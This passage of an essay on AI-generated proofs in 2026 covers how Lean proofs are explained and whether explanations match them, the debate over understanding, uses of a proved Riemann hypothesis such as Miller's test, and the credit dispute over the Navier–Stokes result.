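Language models now do much of this translation. *AIProver* (2026) explains why they are better at turning Lean into prose than at the reverse. A written theorem may not mention that a set has to be non-empty, so a model translating it into Lean has to guess the missing assumption. In Lean, every assumption is already written out. The main dangers in translating Lean into prose are that the model leaves something out or gradually changes the meaning, so a second model compares each draft with the code.

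A program can also translate by fixed rules, without a language model. It cannot invent a step, but people generally expect the result to sound stiff. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) argues that such translations can be fluent. Fluency would not solve the problem of emphasis. If we translated all eight rows of the table of steps into good English, the reader would still have to find the important one.

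A reader of a very long proof may prefer to ask a model questions about it. The model can find the relevant code, explain it, and name the Lean theorem so that the reader can check the answer. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, AI agents have already written notes of this kind on the Riemann proof, with every statement linked to a particular theorem and file. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) mentions another set, which goes through the shorter proof unit by unit and which no person has refereed yet.

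*Explorable Proofs* (2026) starts with a written proof, which a model translates into Lean. The Lean version supports explanations that the reader can explore step by step. *Mathematical Koans and Cartan Convexity* (2026) proposes keeping one exact core of a proof and letting AI write a different version for each reader, with more background for one and more examples for another. Every version would have the same theorems and citations, and readers could trace each claim back to the core. This could make a proof much more accessible, though colleagues would find it harder to discuss if each had read a different version.

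### Whether an explanation matches the proof

Suppose we ask a model to explain the Lean proof of the sum formula, and it replies with the pairing argument. The reply is correct and clear, and it probably teaches us more than a faithful explanation would, but it doesn't explain the proof we asked about. This hardly matters for the sum formula, because anyone can check the pairing argument directly. But for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a plausible account of a different argument could contain a serious gap that Lean wouldn't have caught, because it checked only the code.

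In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with the accompanying Lean proof and found that they do not correspond. The written argument may still be correct, but the Lean check does not confirm it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their result concerns all possible texts, so experts may still be able to compare one particular proof with its translation.

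Comparing a formal proof with the written one is difficult, partly because mathematicians have no agreed test for it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) calls a formal proof faithful if it reaches its conclusion in the same way as the written one, but notes that nobody has defined this precisely enough for a computer to check. Its system cuts a written proof into segments and translates each separately, so that both versions at least have the same main stages. So far the system has worked on proofs in Euclidean geometry, where the segments are short.

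Formalizing the explanation itself may be more practical for a long proof. If Lean accepted a version that followed the explanation closely, mathematicians would have a second proof, and it would matter much less whether the explanation matched the original. They would still need to compare the new Lean code with the explanation, but they could follow the explanation's argument.

### Who would do the work

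Even with good tools, somebody has to learn the proof well enough to notice when an explanation is wrong. Cohn thinks going through an AI solution carefully can be extremely unpleasant, though he hopes it is easier than solving the problem from scratch. He says mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they end up understanding it better. Bessis says that under the profession's unwritten rules "expository work counts negative". A young mathematician looking for a permanent job would take a risk by spending a year on someone else's proof, and perhaps a bigger one if the proof came from a machine.

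*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) proposes finding volunteers by sharing AI-generated solutions with researchers who want to work on them. Its writers have more of these solutions than they can digest, and they don't want to flood the literature with badly written papers. The volunteers would find out which ideas are new, credit earlier work, write a paper about the parts they understand and give talks about it. This would suit results that specialists already care about, but many other results might attract no volunteers.

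Explaining the proofs is also expensive. If each of the more than 370 October results took one expert a month to explain, the whole release would take about 31 years of one person's time. Each month would cost several times the $100 to $1,000 that Leech and colleagues estimate for the computing. Anthropic paid staff to work on shortening the Riemann proof, but that was the most famous problem in mathematics, and a company has much less reason to pay for a readable proof of an obscure lemma. Referees do part of this work for ordinary papers, mostly without pay.

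AI will probably make it easier to digest proofs, but it also produces more proofs to digest. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) warns that libraries maintained by AI agents grow faster than anyone can read them. It also repeats Tao's observation that, unless prompted, agents rarely find the reorganizations that would make their proofs readable. Someone therefore has to decide which proofs are worth reorganizing and ask the agents to do it.

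## What an answer is worth without an explanation

Explaining these proofs would take years of expert time, so it matters how much an explanation adds to a theorem a computer has already checked. Jordan Ellenberg thinks it adds almost everything. Cutts recalls that a year before Alpöge's proof, Ellenberg said he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof at all, and added, "I just don't care that that exists." Other mathematicians are glad to have an answer in any form. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found an object whose existence an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. Without AI, "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer," said Engel, one of the mathematicians Quanta interviewed.

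### Thurston's case for understanding

People on Ellenberg's side often quote William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston preferred to start by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems, because the second question assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. To illustrate the difference, he described a beginner who gets a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the printout isn't what they wanted. He thought the quarrel over the four colour theorem also came from a desire for understanding, since few people doubted the theorem or even the proof.

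Thurston meant more by understanding than following the steps. He lists several ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, and what a graph looks like under a powerful microscope. For x² at x = 3, they all give 6. Moving x from 3 to 3.01 raises x² from 9 to 9.0601, an increase about six times the change in x, and under the microscope the curve looks like a straight line of slope 6. Someone who knows only the rule that x² has derivative 2x also gets 6, but would struggle to say what a derivative has to do with a moving car. Thurston warned that the differences between these ways of thinking tend to disappear once we write down a single precise definition, which Lean requires.

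Thurston's evidence came mostly from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years other mathematicians began leaving the subject and advising students not to enter it. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed the departures on his papers, which were hard for anyone without his background, and on his belief that people mainly wanted answers. "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding," he wrote, adding that they also want credit for theorems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent explanatory notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom worked through them in seminars.

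The foliations story weakens the case for blaming AI for the present trouble, since one person working by hand had much the same effect. Thurston told it in an essay responding to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized mathematicians for announcing results without complete proofs and had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this, and cites a warning by Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor about quoting Thurston out of context.

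The situation in 2026 is nearly the reverse of Thurston's. He understood his theorem and his critics wanted a better written record, whereas Alpöge's proof has a complete record but lacks people who understand it. Jaffe and Quinn complained in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston had steered the discussion away from reliability, and Lean now supplies most of the reliability they wanted. Thurston thought that a theorem was reliable mainly because people had thought critically about the ideas, and that formal proofs were "for the present" out of reach and mostly irrelevant. That part of his essay has dated, although he also called formalization a worthwhile project and expected programs like Lean to become part of a mathematician's normal equipment.

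His claim about what mathematicians want has held up better. He wrote that even if one person could prove all the theorems within a community's reach, "they are wasted if nobody else learns them". "Wasted" is too strong, because Kim got some use out of the Hodge result without anybody explaining it.

### Bessis and Collas on where the work lies

Bessis makes a related case with two of his own theorems. The one he considers second best, Theorem 0.5 in an old preprint, was easy to prove, and he knew it was true as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was guessing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He then used one of those definitions to solve a classical problem in his field, which made his reputation. He calls the David Bessis who solved the problem a "social parasite" of the David Bessis who wrote the definitions, whom he considers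 the better mathematician.

On this view, theorems are a by-product. Bessis distinguishes "official math", the deductions from axioms, from "secret math", the intuition people use to find their way around those deductions. AI systems have become very good at official math. Whether they have damaged secret math depends on how much it relied on official math.

Bessis's work on definitions probably depended a good deal on proving theorems. He could tell that his definitions were good partly because of what followed from them, and other people noticed them for the same reason. A definition from which nobody can prove anything is usually a bad one. If AI can prove theorems with little effort, people might test new definitions much faster. That would help the kind of mathematics Bessis values most, though it would not help anyone recognize which of a thousand workable definitions deserves a name.

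Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and understanding its product. A mathematician has to rebuild that understanding personally, with help from papers and seminars, so it cannot be mass-produced. Collas concedes that machines may one day choose good definitions too, but says somebody would still have to recognize them as good. "An oracle answers; a science explains," he writes, and he worries that mathematicians will exchange one for the other without noticing. This seems right about explanation in general, but whether an oracle's answers are only residue depends on what people can do with them.

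### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede go further than Thurston, who never denied that the four colour theorem had a proof. We can set out their argument in four lines:

1. A proof has to give mathematicians reasons to believe a theorem that do not rest on somebody else's word.
2. An argument can do this only if mathematicians can grasp it and share it, so that any of them could in principle go back and check it alone.
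3. Mathematicians cannot yet grasp or share the AI's argument for the Riemann hypothesis.
4. So that argument is not yet a proof.

A critic would deny the second premise. A sceptic can repeat the Lean check without taking anyone's word for the result, and the kernel is short enough for people to read and understand. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that the sceptic has learned only that a correct argument exists, without seeing the reasons for the theorem. That is true, but it seems to be a complaint about understanding, and the premise was supposed to be about justification.

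The words "in principle" cause another difficulty. Reading the original Lean code would take one person years, but it is possible in principle, especially for a group, so the code satisfies a generous reading of the premise. If we insist that one person should be able to read the whole proof in practice, we exclude the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which few philosophers would want to do. De Toffoli and Duede could say that its 500 articles are at least written for people and that experts understood each one. But then their argument only requires that somebody understands each part, and no longer that one person could check the whole alone.

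A readable argument does not always give better reasons for belief than an unreadable one. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil posted the draft of Masullo's rival proof, written without AI, in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Vakil reported that Brian Conrad had been studying the draft closely for months and that it was looking good. The group that later formalized Masullo's proof found that it assumed what it was meant to prove, so anyone who had to bet on one of the two proofs that afternoon would have done better to choose Alpöge's, which nobody could read. De Toffoli and Duede allow for such cases, since they say that mathematicians sometimes mistake a faulty argument for a proof.

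Their conclusion is about the word "proof". If we accepted it, we would need another word for what Alpöge released, but it would not change how certain we are that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Older complaints make the point about understanding without redefining anything. In a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, the number theorist Michael Harris quotes Frank Bonsall, who objected to the four colour proof because personal understanding is impossible "if part of the argument is hidden away in a box". Harris prefers Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof is one "that makes us wiser", which allows for bad proofs that are still proofs.

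### What people can do with a bare answer

An answer without an explanation ends a search, which is most useful when people have been searching in the wrong place. After the 1996 paper said that Engel's object could not exist, mathematicians had little reason to look for it. Now they think the paper is wrong, and Engel expects them to generalize the construction into "a little bit of a zoo". Anyone who relied on the paper also has to check the work that depended on it.

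An answer can also show people where to look next. Collas doubts that counterexamples do this. He compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction, which doesn't show where else to look. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture suggests he is too pessimistic. Van den Essen found an elementary route to it by searching for something he already knew was there, and Gao found a family of other counterexamples. But they had the formula to study, and would have learned much less from being told only that the conjecture was false. Number theorists would have learned even less in November from being told only that the Riemann hypothesis was true, because almost all of them already believed it.

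The clearest benefit is that other proofs can use the answer as a step. For example, we can follow how Gary Miller's test for primes relies on the generalized Riemann hypothesis without knowing anything about Alpöge's proof.

Suppose we want to know whether 2,047 is prime. We choose a smaller positive number a and look at the remainders its powers leave when divided by 2,047. If 2,047 is prime, then a²⁰⁴⁶ leaves remainder 1, by a theorem of Fermat. Since a²⁰⁴⁶ is the square of a¹⁰²³, and only 1 and −1 have square 1 modulo a prime, a¹⁰²³ must then leave remainder 1 or 2,046, which is the same as −1 modulo 2,047.

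With a = 2 the remainder is 1, and 2,047 passes. With a = 3 the remainder is 1,565, so 2,047 cannot be prime. Its factors are 23 and 89, although the test doesn't find them. For numbers such as 561, where half of n − 1 is still even, the test keeps halving the exponent and checks a few more remainders.

A composite number might pass the test for every a we have time to try. Miller showed that this cannot happen if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and Eric Bach later showed that, under the same hypothesis, every composite n fails for some a below 2(ln n)². This limit is about 116 for 2,047 and just under a million for a number with 300 digits, so a computer can try every a below it and, if the hypothesis is true, be certain of the result.

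The reason is that the values of a that fail to show n is composite belong to a set that is closed under multiplication and contains at most half of the relevant remainders. If the set contained every small number, it would contain every small prime, and the small primes would then be spread too unevenly among the remainders for the generalized Riemann hypothesis to hold.

Miller's and Bach's arguments have the form "if the generalized hypothesis is true, the test works". Alpöge's theorem proves the hypothesis, so the test works, and nobody had to change the older papers. The practical effect is small, because software usually tries a few random values of a and accepts a tiny chance of error, and a slower test that needs no hypothesis has existed since 2002. But the test is a good example of how an unexplained theorem can be useful, because everyone who uses it can understand why it depends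 on the hypothesis without needing to know why the hypothesis holds.

For many such theorems, less than the full hypothesis is enough. After OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that, in a sense, the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already followed from it. The qualification "in a sense" matters for Miller's test. Jesse Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, proved a version that keeps the real parts of the zeros at or below 1 − 1/6000. From that version, a standard argument gives a limit on *a* that grows like the 6,000th power of the number of digits, while Bach's limit grows like the square. Theorists would call both tests fast, but only the test using Bach's limit is practical.

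Some theorems that assume the extended Riemann hypothesis are still conditional, because Axiom has proved only part of it. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the extended hypothesis as the third rung of a ladder, above the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, covers number fields in which every version of every number is real. The field built from √2 qualifies, because its other version uses −√2. The paper also covers CM fields, which are associated with the kind of symmetry that CM abelian varieties have. But Hooley's theorem on repeating decimals assumes the hypothesis for fields that contain roots such as the cube root of 10, which has one real version and two complex ones. Axiom's theorem does not cover those fields,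 so Hooley's theorem is still conditional.

### Settling a question and making new mathematics

Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof in May, distinguishes settling a famous question from generating new mathematics. People used to expect the two together, because a problem that no known method had solved seemed to need a new one. That expectation was a large part of why some questions became famous.

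The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis went against this expectation. According to Quanta Magazine, it introduced no new concepts but brought out hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". But when Claude produced an earlier, partial result on the distribution of primes in August, James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to provide one.

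Both results also led quickly to further theorems. Recent work on Artin's conjecture, presumably OpenAI's October manuscript, had proved that a strip of width one millionth contains no zeros, but only for certain number fields. By 12 October Thorner had widened the strip to 1/6000 and extended the result to every number field. Cureton and Thorner then widened it to 1/32. In the paper of 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom combined Cureton and Thorner's result with Alpöge and Claude's method to prove that all the relevant zeros lie on the line for the fields it covers. If new theorems and a reusable method count as new mathematics, the Riemann proof produced some almost at once.

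Litt's distinction is more useful if we take "new mathematics" to mean concepts and questions. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's model Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Thomas Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a subject that consists largely of finding good general definitions. Both remarks may already be out of date, and Alpöge's chains of theta lifts could turn out to be a new concept as well as a new method. This is hard to tell at the moment, because people have to understand a concept to decide whether it is worth keeping.

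### Three accounts of understanding

So far "understanding" has meant several things. Harris surveys recent attempts by philosophers to define it and observes that no two agree. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Lea Morris say that we understand a proof when we can rationally reconstruct its underlying plan. Jeremy Avigad, who is also an experienced formalizer, treats understanding as having the abilities that let us reason successfully. Another account describes it as a relation between a person and a part of mathematics. This relation typically involves several things, including unifying facts, but cannot be reduced to any one of them.

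A reader of Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample does well on all three, even though an AI system found the formula. The reader knows the plan, can use it on a new cubic, and can connect the strange formula with familiar facts about factoring.

Someone studying the Riemann proof with Claude's help would get a good part of the plan from Rubinstein's guide, although one section lists what remains to be written up. This reader could probably explain why the proof compares two limits on a volume. Some steps may have no plan behind them, because a program tried combinations until one worked. Hamami and Morris's account may still apply to these steps, since a rational reconstruction doesn't have to match what happened. If we can make up a good reason for a step that the program found by accident, we have understood something.

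The ability account is harder to apply. A reader may be able to adapt the proof to a new family of functions with Claude's help, but may not be able to start without it. Thorner's paper is an intermediate case. AxiomProver generated and verified the proofs, but Thorner knew what to generalize, and could report that the hardest part was formalizing older work by David Kazhdan and Samuel Patterson so that it applied to every number field. Few people have these abilities, but they are different from being able to prove the theorem at a blackboard. One reasonable test is whether the reader would notice if the AI's adaptation proved something slightly different from what they had asked for.

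Unification is the easiest to imitate. Any chatbot can tell a reader that the Riemann proof combines an idea of Chebyshev's with one of Stepanov's, and the reader can repeat this without understanding it. The reader understands it when they can look at a calculation and see which idea it uses. Harris suggests that whether we think AI systems understand mathematics may depend on which philosopher we prefer, and the same seems true of people who rely on AI systems. But the accounts agree more than he implies about how to test understanding, which is to ask the reader to do something the explanation didn't cover.

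### The comparison with empirical science

Cutts thinks AI is making mathematics more like a natural science. The person who found a proof used to be the person who interpreted it, but now a machine can do the finding. Scientists often use a result long before anyone explains it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and it relieved patients' headaches throughout that time.

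The comparison fits some of what has happened. Aryal counted repetitions in OpenAI's Lean proofs, and Takamatsu and colleagues measured which parts of the Riemann proof were unused, much as biologists might study an unfamiliar organism. It also fits earlier history. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer found their conjecture in the early 1960s by looking at computer calculations, and number theorists relied on the Riemann hypothesis for decades because of the evidence for it.

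The comparison works less well for a finished proof. Before 1971 doctors knew how aspirin had affected the patients they had observed, but another patient might react differently, and knowing the mechanism helps to predict who will. A theorem holds in every case it covers. Miller's test won't fail on some unusual number just because nobody understands the Riemann proof, so mathematicians can safely use a result without an explanation. Scientists also have to do more experiments to find an explanation, whereas mathematicians already have the entire argument in the Lean files but can't take it in.

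A proof is also less urgent in practice than a drug. Harris points out that computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly enough that, for all commercial purposes, it was as good as proved. Engineers didn't need the theorem the way patients needed aspirin. Mathematicians wanted it, he says, because if the primes had followed some hidden pattern, they would have wanted to know why. He connects this with Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", according to which an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. A proof that leaves the reason hidden in 17 million lines therefore achieves less of its purpose than an unexplained drug does.

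### Delayed or lost

Almost everyone in this debate would accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that it would be better to understand why. They disagree about whether that understanding will simply come later or whether some of it never will.

Recent cases suggest that the explanation is only delayed, at least for famous results. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample within two days, and experts worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in about two weeks. For Engel's object, Mohammed Abouzaid said that a formal proof was making people confident in the statement but that the effort to digest the argument had "just begun". Mathematicians also sometimes keep looking for a better explanation after they have an answer. They were still finding new proofs of the four colour theorem fifty years after the first.

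Thurston would probably have been less confident. In 2010, he wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians" that spreads understanding (quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019). If people leave a subject, much of what they knew is lost even though their papers remain. By 1994, he thought few mathematicians understood foliations nearly as well as the experts of his youth had. Bessis noticed a similar problem on a smaller scale. He announced his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping a younger mathematician would write it up. He later realized that claiming the result had removed their reason to do so. An AI company that publishes hundreds of results at once could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

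A machine's proof can also prevent or delay understanding that mathematicians would have gained without it. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood showed, assuming a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved this without the assumption, and the methods he developed for sums over primes became standard tools. If a machine had proved that form of the hypothesis in 1924, nobody would have needed Vinogradov's proof to establish this theorem, and number theorists might have waited much longer for his methods. A good explanation of the machine's proof would not have replaced them, because they came from a different argument.

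It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because we can't list the ideas that people would have had if they had spent another fifty years failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, after the 167 they had already spent. Alpöge's proof may also lead to ideas that nobody would have reached otherwise. Tao seems to expect both losses and gains. McBurnett quotes him as saying in October that mathematics was entering an era in which exciting new things are possible, "but some things are being lost".

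AI companies may have their own reason to keep people explaining things. According to Collas, practitioners report that models trained on published papers and online forums did worse than the companies had hoped, so the companies commissioned new texts from mathematicians. But a company could stop paying for them once its models no longer need them.

So the disagreement is mostly about what mathematicians will do once a theorem has been proved and there is no credit left for proving it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis will have plenty of readers, but many of the October results answer questions that only a handful of people have worked on. For those results, the history of foliations is probably a better guide than the history of the four colour theorem.

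## Who gets the credit and who owns the proof

Thurston observed that mathematicians want both understanding and credit for their theorems. It can be hard to say who deserves the credit for an AI proof, because a company, its employees, an outside mathematician and the model may all have contributed, along with people whose papers the model learned from. It helps to ask separately who wrote the paper, who had the proof first, who should get any prize, and who has legal rights over the text. The answers can differ even for a proof by one person. Grigori Perelman was the first to prove the Poincaré conjecture and wrote the papers containing the proof, but he turned down the million-dollar prize, and anyone may use the theorem without asking him.

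Journals and preprint servers set the rules on authorship, mathematicians settle priority by custom, prize committees follow their own rules, and courts decide copyright and patent claims.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The fiercest dispute over credit in 2026 was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. The Millennium Prize Problem about these equations is whether a smooth motion can develop a singularity, which Quanta Magazine describes as an infinitely small part of the fluid beginning to flow infinitely fast. No real fluid can do that, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at that point. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, makes a singularity harder to produce because it tends to smooth out the motion.

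Charles Fefferman's official version of the problem lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. Statements A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern a space that repeats in every direction. According to A and B, the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. According to C and D, the motion can break down, but a smooth outside force is allowed. C is therefore not the exact opposite of A, because both are true if the fluid breaks down only when an outside force acts on it.

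A much simpler equation shows what the force has to do. Suppose the speed u of a toy fluid changes at the rate u² + f, where f is the force. With no force, a fluid at rest stays at rest. We would like its speed at time t to be

u = 1/(1 − t) − (1 − t),

which is 0 at the start and grows without limit as t approaches 1. This speed changes at the rate 1/(1 − t)² + 1, and its square is 1/(1 − t)² − 2 + (1 − t)². The force is the difference, 3 − (1 − t)². The two terms that become infinite cancel, and the force rises gently from 2 to 3 while the speed becomes infinite. If we ask for twice this speed, the terms no longer cancel and the force has to be infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow.

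The real equations also involve pressure, viscosity and three dimensions, but OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a similar balance. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out "like spaghetti", shrinking as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations become huge but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

The toy fluid can also break down without a force if it starts with speed 1 instead of 0. Its speed is then 1/(1 − t). This unforced version is harder for the real equations, and many experts had it in mind when they thought about the prize.

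### The dispute of September 2026

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for most of a year on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed singularities using rough forces, and Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted to do it with smooth ones. They used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they obtained a singularity for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and a week later they had checked it in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof the most horrendous he had ever read, so they began rewriting it in a form people could follow.

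On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The rumour was wrong, but a model OpenAI was training had just improved greatly, and OpenAI decided to try it on all the open Millennium Prize Problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity for the Euler equations without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of statements C and D on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is more than the prize.

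Meanwhile Buckmaster had learned of the rumour and guessed that it was about him and Alpöge. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that they had results they were confident in and would post soon. The two sides spoke on 6 September. The following evening Buckmaster published the Euler result, two related ones and a statement accusing OpenAI of pressuring him. OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours later.

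In his statement, Buckmaster says that OpenAI started work after information about his and Alpöge's progress had reached it, and that its staff at first understated how much people had helped the model. He says the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and that he could not get an answer about whether OpenAI had trained on them. He adds that he is not accusing anyone of using the pair's data, because he does not know whether anyone did. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Live Science used that question as its headline.

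Bubeck's reply appears in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had withdrawn it immediately. He denied ever asking to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work. He said they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of that version. The two accounts may be more similar than they sound, because Buckmaster also describes a proposal that he alone write up OpenAI's result. Bubeck and Buckmaster still disagree about how the conversation went, and nobody independent has examined it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck and everyone else had acted with integrity.

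OpenAI's own account partly supports Buckmaster on human help. Bubeck had told Alpöge there was "very little human input", but staff chose which problems to continue with and passed useful ideas between groups of agents. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz reports that Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared this to a bumblebee carrying pollen. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they probably helped more with organizing the search than with the mathematics.

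It is still unclear whether the pair's data helped OpenAI solve the problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dates don't rule this out either, because OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, after the pair had finished their Euler proof. TNW suggests finding out which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

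Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, an approach that almost nobody else he knew of was exploring. This evidence seems weaker now than it did to him then. OpenAI says it gave some groups of agents statements C and D, which mention a force, so those groups would naturally have looked for one. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, where they might have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers.

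### Who was first

Mathematicians usually credit the first person to make a correct proof public. Carl Friedrich Gauss said he had worked out much of non-Euclidean geometry decades before anyone published it, but the credit went mainly to János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky, who did publish. By this custom the two sides were first with different theorems:

| Equations | With a smooth outside force | With no outside force |
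|---|---|---|
| Euler | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, 8 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

The results on the right are stronger because a singularity without a force is also one with a force of zero. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Matei Coiculescu, also released a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations, which Tao considered the best digested of the results announced that day.

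Bubeck's first message to Alpöge offered the pair "all the academic accolades" for the Navier–Stokes result. At the time, OpenAI believed the pair had solved it too, but they had proved only the Euler result, so accepting would have meant taking credit for a theorem they hadn't proved. Priority depends on what people have proved and published, and the parties cannot really settle it between themselves.

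Mathematicians have always known that hearing a problem is solvable makes it easier to solve. A rival would normally still have needed months or years, but OpenAI needed four days. A mathematician who spends a few weeks making a proof readable may now lose priority to a company that has heard only that a solution exists. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers earlier than they wanted, and Buckmaster apologized for the writing, calling the Euler paper "AI slop".

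### The rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Two months later Alpöge's own announcement put other people under the same pressure. Alessandro Masullo had been working on a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for over a decade (Gibbons, *How do mathematicians verify a proof?*, 2026). Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and the plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it. Instead Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted all 940 pages within hours of Alpöge's announcement. He hoped that people would quickly check and formalize the draft and fill any small gaps. According to Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Conrad later said that they had faced "two unpalatable options": releasing an unfinished paper or letting an AI company take the credit.

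Masullo's draft, *The Music of the Primes*, starts from a formula of André Weil's that has the primes on one side and the zeros on the other. In 1998, Alain Connes found a new way to derive this kind of formula, but it worked for only finitely many primes at a time. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) explains that Masullo tried to extend Connes's method to all the primes. He also measured functions much more coarsely than usual, so that only zeros within a narrow strip around the line would appear in the formula. If the formula still balanced however narrow the strip became, no zeros could lie off the line.

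About eight hours after the first post, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reported that Vakil thought Masullo would have to resolve these problems before anyone could accept the proof. The draft turned out to assume what it was meant to prove, so Masullo has no claim to priority unless somebody can replace the faulty step, though parts of the 940 pages may still be useful.

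If the draft had been correct, it would have been much harder to say who was first. Conrad could have confirmed that Masullo's argument existed months before Alpöge's, but Alpöge would still have published first. Many mathematicians would probably have credited both. Because the draft was wrong, Masullo gained little from its early release except a very public search for errors. He might well have found the faulty step himself during the year at Stanford.

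### Who counts as the author

In pure mathematics, authors normally appear in alphabetical order, so the order of names doesn't show who contributed most. This makes the offer to be "lead author" slightly odd. Mathematicians have listed machines as authors before. Since the 1980s, Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as a co-author on papers under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad.

Most publishers would not allow a language model to be listed as an author. In 2023 the preprint server arXiv barred listing an AI tool as an author and said that everyone who signs a paper is fully responsible for its contents, however they produced them. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took a similar position that year, arguing that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper or declare a conflict of interest. The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement by researchers, also has a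 clause on human authorship.

These rules fit a proof like Alpöge's rather awkwardly. He signed the note that announced it, but he could not personally vouch for every step. Lean checks that the proof is correct, which relieves the author of much of the usual responsibility. It cannot check whether an idea came from somebody else's paper, so readers still depend on the author mainly for that. An author who doesn't fully understand the proof will have trouble recognizing a borrowed idea.

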